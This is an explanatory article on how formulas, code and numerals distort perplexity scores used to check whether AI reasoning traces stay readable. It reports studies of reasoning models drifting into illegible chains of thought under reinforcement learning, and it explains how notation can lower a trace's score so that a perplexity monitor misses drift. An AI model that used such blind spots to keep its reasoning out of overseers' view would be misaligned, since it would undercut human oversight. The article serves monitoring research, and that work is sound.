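# Mathematical notation, code and numerals in perplexity scores of reasoning traces

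## Perplexity and why it is applied to reasoning traces

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a piece of text. A language model is a program that works out which word is likely to come next. The idea is decades old (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023, *Language Models*), but training such models to write out their working before they answer is much newer. This working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and can run from a few lines of arithmetic to many pages.

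Reasoning traces matter for safety because a person or a monitoring program can read them to see how a model reached its answer, but this only works while the trace stays in readable language. Perplexity under a second model may offer a quick but imperfect check, since a trace that has drifted into private jargon should be harder to predict than one that resembles ordinary writing. The check is imperfect because traces are also full of formulas, code and numbers, which can be hard to predict even when nothing is wrong with them.

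### Surprisal, entropy and perplexity

A language model reads text in tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a symbol or a group of digits. At each position the model gives every token it knows a probability, based on the text so far. The surprisal of the token that actually comes is

$$s_t = -\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

and its unit is the bit. A token with probability 1/2 carries one bit of surprisal, and a token with probability 1/64 carries six. Perplexity is two raised to the average surprisal over all N tokens:

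$$\mathrm{PPL} = 2^{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} s_t}$$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Many papers, including the survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), calculate perplexity with natural logarithms and powers of *e*, but using another base for both gives the same result. The measure dates to 1977 work by Jelinek and colleagues, according to *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025).

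Take the sentence "So the total is 37." The probabilities below are invented, to give round numbers.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| So | 1/16 | 4 |
| the | 1/4 | 2 |
| total | 1/16 | 4 |
| is | 1/2 | 1 |
| 37 | 1/64 | 6 |
| . | 1/2 | 1 |

The surprisals add up to 18 bits over six tokens, an average of 3 bits each, which gives a perplexity of 8. The number accounts for 6 of the 18 bits. The other five tokens average 2.4 bits, which would give a perplexity of about 5.3.

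Entropy is the surprisal that the model's forecast implies before the next token arrives:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}) \log_2 p(v \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where *v* runs over the whole vocabulary. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 64 numbers after the word "is", the entropy there is 6 bits, and whichever number comes will carry 6 bits of surprisal. Nothing odd has happened. Six bits of surprisal at a place where the entropy was half a bit is a different matter, because there the model had settled on something specific and something else came. Perplexity adds up both cases in the same way.

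A model's average loss over whole texts can be split in a related way. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the standard decomposition into the entropy of the text's source plus a divergence term, which measures how far the model's predictions are from that source. No model's average loss can be lower than the entropy, an idea the paper traces to Shannon's analysis of printed English. A text can therefore score high because it is inherently unpredictable or because the scoring model is a poor fit for texts of that kind.

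The model that computes perplexity, called the reference model, need not be the one that wrote the text. For judging language it probably shouldn't be, because a model tends to assign high probability to its own habits, however strange they are. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of personal narratives rewritten by AI systems, uses GPT-2, a small and old model, as an outside reference for this purpose. The human originals had a perplexity of 22.8, compared with 17.7 for rewrites by GPT-5.4, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human writing was less predictable than the rewrites, so a lower perplexity doesn't mean that a text is more human.

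### The perplexity of a mixed text

Because perplexity rests on an average over tokens, the score of a mixed text follows from the scores of its parts. Let a trace hold $n_P$ tokens of prose and $n_F$ tokens of notation, N in all. Then

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \mathrm{PPL}_P^{\,n_P/N} \times \mathrm{PPL}_F^{\,n_F/N}$$

The perplexity of a text divided into any number of parts is the geometric mean of the parts' perplexities, weighted by each part's share of the tokens. The mean is geometric because the average surprisal of the whole is the weighted arithmetic mean of the parts' averages, and raising two to that power turns the sum into a product. In the sentence above, five tokens with a perplexity of 5.3 and one token with a perplexity of 64 give an overall perplexity of 8.

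Some further invented figures show how much room this leaves:

| Share of notation | Perplexity of prose | Perplexity of notation | Perplexity of whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8 | 32 | 12.1 |
| 60% | 8 | 32 | 18.4 |
| 30% | 8 | 2 | 5.3 |

The prose is equally predictable in all three rows. The whole-trace score more than triples between the lowest and the highest.

The rule holds only if every token keeps the surprisal it had in the full text. Deleting the formulas and scoring the remaining prose alone removes part of the prose tokens' context, which changes their surprisals. The shares count tokens, not characters, so a formula gets more weight if the model's tokenizer splits it into many small pieces.

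### Why traces can become hard to read

Developers can teach a model to reason by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce worked solutions and every token of the working counts. Outcome-based reinforcement learning is different. The model writes its own attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write the reward as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. For a prompt *x*, a trace *z* and a correct answer *y*, training then pushes up

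$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

where π stands for the model's probabilities. The trace only appears inside the sum. Clean English and gibberish earn the same reward if both lead to *y*, so nothing in the reward holds the trace to ordinary language.

Sullivan and Koller prove that supervised fine-tuning limits language drift, the movement of a model's writing away from how people would write the same reasoning, while this kind of reinforcement learning does not. The missing limit permits drift but, as they note, does not cause it on its own. In their experiments on school mathematics, two small models wrote traces that were harder for other language models to follow after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning. A third model, which could already do much of the task before training, showed almost no difference.

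DeepSeek had earlier reported "poor readability and language mixing" in a larger model, R1-Zero, as Sullivan and Koller recount. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, then looked for the problem across 14 models. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3 235B, and six of Anthropic's Claude models. The other four were for comparison. Each model answered hard science questions from GPQA-Diamond, and an AI grader scored the traces for illegibility in chunks of about 5,000 characters.

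Every reasoning model outside the Claude family sometimes produced illegible stretches, then returned to clean prose for its final answer. DeepSeek-V3, the base for R1 and R1-Zero, almost never did, which Jose takes as a sign that reinforcement learning was responsible. The text became less legible towards the end of long traces and on harder questions. One R1 trace about a chemical reaction contains the words "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2". The D (deuterium) and the C2 (a numbered carbon atom) are correct notation, but the composer's name is an error. A reference model trained on general text could well assign low probability to all three, and the average would not show which one was the error.

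Jose also tested whether the illegible text helps QwQ reach correct answers. He cut QwQ's traces at the point where the illegibility score reached 6, gave the model only the part before the cut, and asked for an immediate answer. His summary post reports 36% more wrong answers, while the paper's abstract reports a 53% fall in accuracy. If both are relative changes, a fall from about 40% correct to about 19% would produce both figures. He then drew 100 samples from QwQ on each question and compared illegibility with success. The average correlation was close to zero (r = 0.061), positive for some questions and negative for others, so the less legible attempts at a question were not generally more successful.

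The cutting test also discards any sensible reasoning after the first bad patch, as a commenter on the post pointed out. Jose reran it with chunks of 500 characters and got similar results. This addresses the loss of good text inside a bad chunk, but not the loss of good text after it.

nostalgebraist later found a more serious problem in *r1 cot illegibility revisited* by rerunning Jose's code on a copy of R1 hosted by a different company. Mean illegibility fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and the share of traces scoring 7 or more fell from 20% to zero. The new host's R1 also answered more questions correctly, which suggests that the first host had been running a damaged copy. Jose accepted that bad hosting had contaminated his results and that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. He thinks, but isn't confident, that the Qwen results depend less on the host. QwQ, the model in both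 of his tests, is a Qwen model.

This makes the case for drift weaker than the paper suggested, but the case doesn't rest on R1 alone. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (2026) reports small models that learned to scatter foreign words and web code through their traces while still getting the arithmetic right. The training conditions were unrealistic, with a sampling temperature (a setting for how randomly a model picks its tokens) of up to 1.5. In one trace, the calculation "$560 / $80 = 7 weeks" is clear even though the text around it is junk.

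### What perplexity offers, and who uses it on traces

Jose's grader was a language model following a prompt, and one commenter who tried to extend his work found that different graders gave inconsistent scores. Human readers are slow and expensive. Perplexity needs no rating scale or judge, and with a fixed reference model anyone should be able to reproduce the number. It also takes little compute, since Just, Ko and Jia (2025) note in *The Signal is in the Steps* that the average log probability of a trace takes one pass of the model over the text. It doesn't require a correct version of the text to compare against, which is why *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) recommends it for spotting garbled messages, though only as a "weak proxy" for fluency.

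Even without notation, perplexity can fail as a proxy for text quality, because repetitive text can score low and well-formed text can score high. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (2025) describes a model that endlessly repeated one clause about divisibility, at a perplexity of 2.99. Among the sample texts in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a repetitive passage had one of the lowest scores, and a well-formed text that used the word "carrot" in an unusual place had the highest.

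Most existing work on traces uses these scores to choose which traces from larger "teacher" models a small "student" model should be trained on. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) introduced GRAPE, which picks the response with the highest average log probability, and therefore the lowest perplexity, under the student. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) similarly looks for correct traces that the student could plausibly have produced itself. *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation* (2025) looks instead at how much a trace changes the student's perplexity.

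Selecting traces by their probability under the student works reasonably well when they all come from a single teacher. Just and colleagues sorted QwQ's traces into thirds by this probability, and training on the least probable third gave an average accuracy of 0.320, against 0.382 for the most probable. The ranking failed across teachers, where the traces with the highest average probability, from Qwen3-32B, produced the worst students. To fix this, they score each reasoning step with only a few preceding steps as context. *LARK* (2026) lists the original score as "global" naturalness and the revised one as "local" naturalness.

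In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 teacher models solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems. Among the six teachers they compare in detail, average surprisal under one student, Qwen-2.5-7B, ranged from 0.55 per token for traces by Magistral-Small to 1.36 for traces by GPT-OSS-20B. If these are natural logarithms (the paper writes only "log"), the perplexities are about 1.7 and 3.9. Because the problems were the same, the gap must come from how each teacher writes, which could include how much notation it uses. The best training results in that comparison came from a teacher whose traces averaged 0.65.

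The closest precedent for the notation problem concerns ordinary words. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, found that probability-based selection favours traces with long steps, regardless of quality. The first token of a step is hard to predict because the reasoning could continue in many ways, and a short step has few other tokens to dilute it. In one of the paper's examples, the step "But again, only some cases are covered." has a perplexity of about 8.6. Without its first token, which has a log probability of −6.69, the perplexity would be about 4.5. A 67-token step that also opens with "But again" has a perplexity of about 1.5. Because the score is a weighted mean, a class of tokens that is hard to predict for reasons unrelated to quality shifts it according to the class's share of the trace. Training on traces selected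 with the first tokens left out of the average gave about 6 percent higher average accuracy than selection by the local method of Just and colleagues.

A few studies use the scores to examine traces. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) scores each sentence of a student's trace under several models to work out which one the student learned it from. *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement* treats a step as unimportant if removing it barely changes perplexity. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) comes closest to measuring drift. It scores traces from reinforcement-learning runs under the base model, the model before that training. Perplexity fell as training continued, whereas a drift alarm would be triggered by a rise. On those mathematics tests, at least, reinforcement learning concentrated the model on solutions it already found likely.

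None of these studies was designed to test whether a person would have written the trace that way. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* comes close, but only proposes base-model perplexity as future work on its junk tokens. There also appears to be no published study that scores the same traces with and without their notation. Anyone who uses perplexity to look for drift therefore has only the equivalent of the last column of the second table above. If one trace scores 12.1 and another 18.4, they can't tell whether the second trace's language has deteriorated or it just contains more algebra.

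## Whether notation scores higher than prose

In published scores from general-purpose language models, mathematics is usually more surprising than prose per character of text. Perplexity is measured per token, however, and by that measure code and mathematics more often score lower than prose. Notation can therefore hide drift in a trace by lowering its average perplexity. It can also raise perplexity and cause a sound, readable trace to be marked as drifted, but such false alarms would be the main error only if notation generally scored higher than prose, as people often assume.

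### Per token and per byte

Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) provide the best-known evidence for the assumption in *The Pile*, which describes an 825 GiB collection of mostly English text in 22 components. These include ArXiv, with research papers in LaTeX, which is used to typeset mathematics; GitHub, with program code; and DM Mathematics, with short problems in subjects such as algebra and calculus. OpenWebText2, which contains web pages linked from well-rated Reddit posts, can stand for ordinary prose. The team scored every component with OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, neither of which had trained on the Pile. They concluded that GPT-3 does poorly on academic writing and on text unlike natural language, such as GitHub and DM Mathematics.

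Their main scores are in bits per byte, the total surprisal of a text divided by its length in bytes. (An ordinary English letter takes up one byte.) An appendix gives perplexity per token for the same models. The figures for GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, and davinci, the largest GPT-3, are:

| Component | Tokens per byte | GPT-2 XL, bits per byte | GPT-2 XL, perplexity | davinci, bits per byte | davinci, perplexity |
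|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText2 | 0.243 | 0.92 | 13.6 | 0.62 | 5.9 |
| ArXiv | 0.353 | 1.14 | 9.3 | 0.77 | 4.5 |
| GitHub | 0.441 | 1.65 | 13.3 | 0.56 | 2.4 |
| DM Mathematics | 0.814 | 2.44 | 8.0 | 2.02 | 5.6 |

All three kinds of notation score higher per byte than web prose under GPT-2 XL, and two of the three do under davinci. All three score lower per token than web prose under both models, though GitHub is only slightly lower under GPT-2 XL.

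The two columns describe the same predictions, because

$$\text{bits per byte} = \text{tokens per byte} \times \log_2 \mathrm{PPL}$$

Surprisal per byte is the number of tokens per byte times the surprisal per token. Under davinci, this is 0.814 × 2.49 = 2.02 for DM Mathematics and 0.243 × 2.56 = 0.62 for web prose. The surprisal per token is nearly equal, so the threefold gap per byte comes from token length. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a tokenizer, built from web text, whose average token covers 4.1 bytes of web prose but only 1.2 bytes of DM Mathematics.

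Gao and colleagues prefer bits per byte because it doesn't depend on the tokenizer, and it is probably the better unit for comparing reference models with different tokenizers. But a perplexity check on traces averages over tokens, so the per-token figures apply there. Notation's short tokens can give it much more weight in that average. A thousand bytes of web prose make about 243 tokens, while a thousand bytes of DM Mathematics make about 814. In a text with equal bytes of each, notation would account for 77 percent of the tokens averaged.

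The comparison isn't entirely fair to prose. The team scored each document separately, in segments of up to 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 2,048 for GPT-3, and tokens late in a segment are easier to predict because more text precedes them. An average ArXiv paper has about 17,000 tokens and an average web page has fewer than 1,000, so the papers had more context. The extra context can't be the whole explanation, though, since the books in the Pile are much longer than the papers and still scored 7.2 under davinci.

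GPT-2 large, the second-largest GPT-2 model, is the one exception to the per-token pattern. Its perplexity was 16.7 on GitHub and 15.1 on web prose, while the smaller GPT-2 medium's was only 7.9 on GitHub. The jump has no obvious cause, but it recurs on the full test set, so it isn't an accident of sampling.

Code has the lowest perplexity of all 22 components, and discussions on the forum Hacker News have the highest, at 12.1. Gao and colleagues nevertheless judge that GPT-3 does poorly on code. They consider raw perplexity misleading across texts with different entropy, so they use a relative measure that allows for how hard each component is to predict. By that measure, GPT-3 predicts code less well than it could, even though code is easy to predict. An uncorrected check of a reasoning trace depends only on raw perplexity.

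### What the reference model has read

Gao and colleagues also ran an experiment that isolates the effect of training data. They trained three models with the same architecture and 1.3 billion parameters, each on about 40 GB of text. One learned from the Pile, one from raw Common Crawl (an unfiltered copy of much of the web) and one from CC-100, a filtered version of that crawl. Converted from bits per byte to perplexity per GPT-2 token, their scores are approximately:

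| Test text | Trained on CC-100 | Trained on raw Common Crawl | Trained on the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText2 | 32 | 21 | 17 |
| ArXiv | 35 | 12 | 4.8 |
| GitHub | 13 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| DM Mathematics | 15 | 9.3 | 3.7 |

Under the CC-100 model, research papers full of LaTeX have slightly higher perplexity than web prose, as is commonly assumed. Under the Pile model, they have less than a third of the perplexity of web prose. The two models differ only in their training text. A "general-purpose" reference model can fall anywhere in this range, and users can't tell where from the label.

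The CC-100 model may be weak partly because a perplexity filter removed notation from its training data. The CC-100 pipeline scored web pages with a model trained on Wikipedia and discarded any page whose perplexity was too high or too low. Gao and colleagues suspect that this filter removed too much of the variety in the crawl. If they are right, it probably removed code and formulas, because the model trained on the unfiltered crawl predicts both far better.

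Training on notation can also make up for having far fewer parameters. The small Pile model equalled davinci on GitHub, at 0.56 bits per byte, and beat it on DM Mathematics, at 1.52 against 2.02. The team presumes that davinci has 175 billion parameters, more than 130 times as many as the small model. On web prose the small model was much worse, at 0.99 against 0.62. A larger reference model would therefore not necessarily score notation and prose more evenly than a smaller one.

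These models are now outdated in capability. Newer open models have probably been trained on much more code and mathematics than GPT-3, which should lower their perplexity on notation further. But GPT-2 is still used as an outside reference, for instance in the 2026 study of rewritten personal narratives, so its scores still matter.

### Code under models trained on code

Other researchers have measured how predictable code is to a model trained on it. Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018), in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, compared five programming languages with English, German and Spanish. They trained separate models for each language, mostly on samples of about 17 million tokens, and tested them on unseen text in the same language. This meant that no language scored worse because its model had been trained on something else.

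The comparison used three language models. The trigram model predicts each token from the two before it, the cache model adds a memory of the last 5,000 tokens, and the LSTM, a small neural network, can use longer context. Java was more predictable than English by about 3.0 bits per token with the trigram model, 5.4 with the cache model and 4.3 with the LSTM. Among the five programming languages, the smallest gap with English was about 2 bits, for Haskell with the trigram model.

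Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?*, sum up this and earlier work by saying that Java's entropy is 3 to 4 bits lower than English's under n-gram models (the family that includes trigrams). They take this to mean that code is 8 to 16 times more predictable, since 2³ = 8 and 2⁴ = 16. That factor should not be applied directly to perplexity scores, because the 2018 figures are differences in medians, whereas perplexity depends on the mean. A few very surprising tokens can raise the mean a lot while barely moving the median. The 2018 tokens also differ from a modern model's. A whole name or quoted string counts as one token, and the researchers removed comments and indentation before scoring.

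Code is so predictable partly because of its grammar. When Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu gave their LSTMs the grammatical structure of Java and English, the gap between the two languages shrank to less than one bit. Given this structure, the larger of two LSTMs predicted 23 percent of Java tokens, mainly brackets, parentheses and dots, with no uncertainty, compared with about 5 percent of English tokens.

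Grammar does not explain all of the difference, however. The researchers also removed keywords, operators and punctuation from code, and function words and punctuation from English. The remaining words were harder to predict in both languages, but Java was still more predictable than English, and the gap grew to 5.5 bits with the trigram model and 6.6 with the LSTM. The researchers suggest that programmers stick to familiar forms because code takes effort to read and write.

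The 2019 study tested that idea by rewriting lines of code without changing what they do, for example turning `i = i+1` into `i = 1+i`. Models trained on ordinary code generally gave the rewritten versions lower probability, and human readers tended to prefer the more probable form. A low perplexity score for notation depends on convention as well as grammar, so a reasoning model that writes correct formulas in an unusual order or style would lose some of this advantage.

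Prose also varies in predictability. In the 2018 study, cooking recipes and United States federal law were far more predictable than a balanced sample of English. Under the LSTM, both came within about 1.2 bits per token of Java. Much of the prose in a reasoning trace is formulaic too, with phrases that recur every few lines, so prose and notation inside a trace may differ much less than a novel and a program do.

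One study seems to contradict all this. Febres, Jaffé and Gershenson (2013), in *Complexity measurement of natural and artificial languages*, report that code has higher entropy than natural-language text of similar length. They analysed 156 English texts, 158 Spanish texts and 49 pieces of software. Their entropy, however, comes from word counts within a single text:

$$h = -\sum_{r=1}^{D} \frac{f_r}{L}\,\log_D \frac{f_r}{L}$$

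Here *L* is the length of the text in words or symbols, *D* is the number of distinct ones, and $f_r$ is how often the symbol of rank *r* occurs. The formula uses no language model or context, so shuffling the words would leave *h* unchanged. Taking the logarithm to base *D* fixes the maximum at 1 for every text, which scales up the entropy of texts with a small vocabulary, such as programs.

The claim is doubtful even on these terms. Febres and colleagues fit one curve for how vocabulary grows with length and another for how entropy depends on the ratio of different symbols to length (*D*/*L*). Together, the curves give an entropy of about 0.90 for English and 0.84 for software in a text of 1,000 symbols. Software has higher entropy only at the same *D*/*L*, which means comparing a software text with a much longer English one. In plain bits per symbol, the same curves give about 7.7 for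 English and 6.1 for software. Individual programs scatter widely around the fitted curve, but this study gives little reason to expect code to have a high perplexity.

### Worked mathematics under later models

Research papers and source files aren't much like reasoning traces. Answers to mathematics problems are closer, and Wu, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *MIXTURE-OF-SKILLS*, scored some of them under three more recent models. They were looking for a way to measure how difficult different sets of training data are. Their appendix gives the average perplexity of the answers, with the question supplied as context, before any fine-tuning:

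| Answers to | Average length in words | Qwen1.5-0.5B | Gemma-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 84 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Medical questions | 147 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 5.9 |
| General chat | 202 | 6.1 | 9.7 | 4.3 |
| Short language tasks | 10 | 37.7 | 49.3 | 29.8 |

Wu and colleagues observe that mathematics commonly has the lowest perplexity although it is difficult for models, and they argue that perplexity is a poor measure of difficulty for formulas and code. The contrast between mathematics and the short language tasks is the most striking in their data but the least informative, because the answers to those tasks average fewer than ten words. Their brevity probably inflates their scores, as it does for short reasoning steps.

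Without that row, mathematics has the lower perplexity in five of the six comparisons, though the margin over medicine under Llama-3-8B is tiny. In the sixth, mathematics is clearly higher than general chat under Llama-3-8B, the largest of the three models. After fine-tuning on all four kinds of data, Llama-3-8B had a perplexity of 2.9 on mathematics and 2.5 on both chat and medicine. So it isn't settled whether mathematics has lower perplexity, even for models released within about a year of each other. These scores also don't separate the symbols from the words, since a worked answer usually contains both.

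Many of the numbers and symbols in a worked answer repeat ones in the question, so they are much easier to predict when the model has the question in its context. Scoring a trace without its question will probably give its notation a higher perplexity than these figures.

### Entropy inside reasoning traces

Evidence from reasoning traces also suggests that much notation is predictable, but it concerns the entropy of the model writing the trace, not the surprisal of a separate reference model. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B answer questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. They collected over a million tokens of its responses and calculated the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's prediction for each token.

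About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, meaning almost no uncertainty, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672, which is about one bit if the paper uses natural logarithms. The team then calculated the average entropy of each token that occurred more than 100 times. Words that turn or connect an argument, such as "however", "wait", "because" and "suppose", had the highest averages, while word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions had the lowest.

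These results say how sure Qwen3-8B was about its own next token. To see what they imply for a perplexity check, let *p* be the writer's forecast at some position and *q* the forecast of the reference model. If the writer samples its token from *p*, the surprisal that the reference can expect is

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\left[-\log_2 q(w)\right] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The reference model's average surprisal splits into entropy and divergence in the same way as a model's average loss, with the writer as the source of the text. Suppose the writer has worked out a sum and gives "37" a probability of 0.99 and "38" a probability of 0.01. The writer's entropy is 0.08 bits. If the reference model can't do the sum and spreads its probability evenly over 64 numbers, its surprisal is 6 bits whichever of the two numbers appears, and about 5.92 of those bits are divergence.

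The equation means that where the writer's entropy is high, as it tends to be before "however" or "suppose", every reference model's surprisal will on average be at least as high. Where the writer's entropy is low, as it tends to be inside a formula, the reference's surprisal can be low but isn't guaranteed to be. The equation assumes that the writer samples at a temperature of 1, as Qwen3-8B did in this study. At lower temperatures the writer picks its most probable token more often than *p* implies, which reduces the lower limit on the reference's surprisal.

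There is some evidence that related models are uncertain in the same places. Wang, Yu and colleagues also trained a Qwen3-14B base model by reinforcement learning. At the end of training, the most uncertain fifth of positions still overlapped with the base model's by nearly 87 percent. This makes it more likely that a base model would assign high probability to a trained model's formulas. It is weaker evidence for a reference model from another family, which was trained on different data.

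Later researchers disagree about what token entropy shows about reasoning. Wang, Yu and colleagues call high-entropy tokens "forks" because the reasoning could go several ways at those points. In their experiments, making the model's choices less random at forks hurt its accuracy more than doing so elsewhere. Other researchers have used entropy to decide which parts of a trace to delete, but they disagree about whether to keep the high-entropy or the low-entropy parts.

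*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests both views against random deletion, using six models from the gpt-oss, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. The researchers cut each trace to a chosen fraction of its length, then asked the model for an immediate answer. When they kept or dropped whole sentences, choosing by entropy was not reliably better than choosing at random. With gpt-oss-20b on the 2025 AIME, at moderate to heavy compression, random selection preserved 78 to 90 percent of the original accuracy, compared with 60 to 89 percent for keeping the most uncertain sentences and 40 to 79 percent for keeping the least uncertain ones.

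When they selected single tokens instead, keeping the low-entropy ones beat random selection only in mathematics. They attribute this to numbers, which had low entropy in mathematical traces and carried much of the content. In a version of the test that restored each kept token's original internal state, keeping only the numbers worked better than keeping all the low-entropy tokens, and keeping the low-entropy tokens without the numbers worked worse than keeping random ones.

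This undermines the idea that entropy marks the important parts of a trace. The observation about notation still holds, and is if anything stronger, because numbers had low entropy in several model families, not just one Qwen model. The paper's explanation is that a model which writes digits one at a time has only ten to choose from. That seems incomplete, because an even choice among ten digits has 3.3 bits of entropy, far more than most tokens in the Qwen3-8B traces. Many digits in a trace must be predictable for another reason, probably because they copy or follow from numbers already in the context.

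### Which notation is cheap

Better models reduce perplexity much more on some kinds of notation than on others. GitHub's perplexity fell from 16.7 with the smallest GPT-2 to 2.4 with davinci, whereas that of DM Mathematics only fell from 9.9 to 5.6. Much of a source file consists of brackets, keywords and names that have appeared before, and a better model can learn to predict these. DM Mathematics is full of arbitrary numbers. One sample asks for the second derivative of "-91419126*m**2 - 162128943*m" and gives the answer −182838252.

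No model could predict the coefficients in that question, because nothing earlier determines them. The answer is exactly twice the first coefficient, so a model that can do the multiplication could predict every digit, while one that can't would assign low probability to several tokens in a row. Similarly, in reasoning traces, a closing bracket should be easy to predict for nearly any reference model, and a number copied from the line above usually should be too. The result of a long calculation may be easy to predict only for a reference model that can follow the calculation.

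This mixture determines whether notation raises or lowers a trace's score. Suppose a trace has equal numbers of prose and code tokens, and each half scores as its kind of text did under davinci, 5.9 for prose and 2.4 for code. The perplexity of the whole trace would be √(5.9 × 2.4), or about 3.8. The perplexity of its prose could rise from 5.9 to about 14 before the whole trace scored as high as ordinary web prose, so a threshold set on ordinary prose would miss a serious decline in the trace's language. Under GPT-2 large, which gave code a slightly higher perplexity than prose, the same trace would score a little above the threshold even with nothing wrong in it.

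## Why digit strings are hard to predict

A number in a reasoning trace may be copied from earlier in the trace, calculated, or new, such as a measurement or a trial value. Copied numbers are usually easy to predict and new ones are not, while the predictability of calculated numbers depends on how well the reference model does arithmetic. The score also depends on how the tokenizer splits the digits, so the same few numbers can have a perplexity of 4 under one reference model and 40 under another.

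### Copied, computed and new numbers

Suppose a problem asks whether multiplying a number by 37 and then by 27 is the same as multiplying it by 999. A trace might begin, "Try 684. 684 × 37 = 25308."

The first 684 in the trace is new. If a reference model assigns equal probability to all three-digit strings, each digit has a probability of 1/10 and a surprisal of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, so the whole number has a surprisal of 9.97 bits. A better model could do little to reduce this, because the writer could have tried almost any number. A trace that contains many such trial values will therefore tend to have a higher perplexity than one that goes straight to the answer, even if it is clearly written.

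The second 684 and the 37 are copies, so they should have very little surprisal if the problem is in the reference model's context. The remaining surprisal comes from the choice of which number to copy. The multiplication by 27 could have come first, and a model that gave the two numbers equal probability would assign one bit of surprisal to the "3" of 37 and none to the "7".

A model that can multiply 684 by 37 should predict every digit of the result, 25308, while a model that treats the digits as random gives them 5 × 3.32 = 16.6 bits of surprisal. Most reference models probably fall somewhere in between. The last digit must be 8, because 4 × 7 = 28, and a rough estimate narrows down the first digit, so the middle digits are likely to hold most of the surprisal.

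New numbers in real text are slightly predictable. By Benford's law, small leading digits are more common in many kinds of data, with a probability of 30 percent for a leading 1 and less than 5 percent for a leading 9. *Benford's Curse* (2025) argues that this makes the number tokens in training data uneven too. But learning this pattern lowers the average surprisal of the leading digit only slightly, from 3.17 bits if all nine digits were equally likely to 2.88.

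### Whether a reference model can do the calculation

Models that can do long arithmetic when they reason at length often can't when they reason little or not at all. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight large models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. GPT-5 gave the exact product in 97.8 percent of multiplications with maximal reasoning but only 14.2 percent with minimal reasoning. The seven models tested with little or no reasoning got between 14 and 23 percent of multiplications and between 50 and 82 percent of additions right.

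The lower figures are the better guide to how a reference model performs, because it scores a trace in a single pass and can't write out any working. They probably exaggerate the problem, though, because most calculations in a trace are easier than these and the trace often includes the intermediate steps.

Kreitner and colleagues also measured how many leading digits were right before the first error. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's average score on multiplication was 30.9 out of 100, where 20 corresponds to the first three of 15 digits. The average is about 19 without the products it got exactly right, so even its wrong answers tended to begin with about three correct digits. A long product in a trace may be easy to predict at the start and close to random after that.

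Sums can instead be hard to predict at the first digit. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) used probes, which read information from a model's internal states, to test which digits of a three-digit sum a model has computed before it writes the first. In Gemma and Mistral, which write one digit at a time, the probes recovered the last digit with an accuracy below 0.24 and the middle digit notably more accurately. The paper conjectures that these models look only one digit ahead for a carry. In 256 + 145 = 401, the first digit is 4 only because the carry from the last column causes another carry in the middle column. Looking one column ahead gives 5 + 4 = 9, with no carry, so the model would probably favour 3.

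Llama-3 writes all three digits as one token, and the probes recovered every digit from that token with high accuracy. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) explains that a model with multi-digit tokens has to do the whole calculation in one pass, while a single-digit model can leave the later digits for later passes.

A number close to the one a model predicts doesn't necessarily have lower surprisal than a distant one. The standard training loss treats all wrong number tokens alike, as *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) points out, so it doesn't directly train a model that predicts 685 to give 684 more probability than 102. *DEL* (2026) describes newer losses that take the distance between digits into account. Reference models trained with them might give lower surprisal to results that they can estimate but not calculate. With current models, a correct result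 that the reference model can't calculate may have the same surprisal as a wrong one, and only recomputing the sum will show which is correct.

### How digit grouping changes the score

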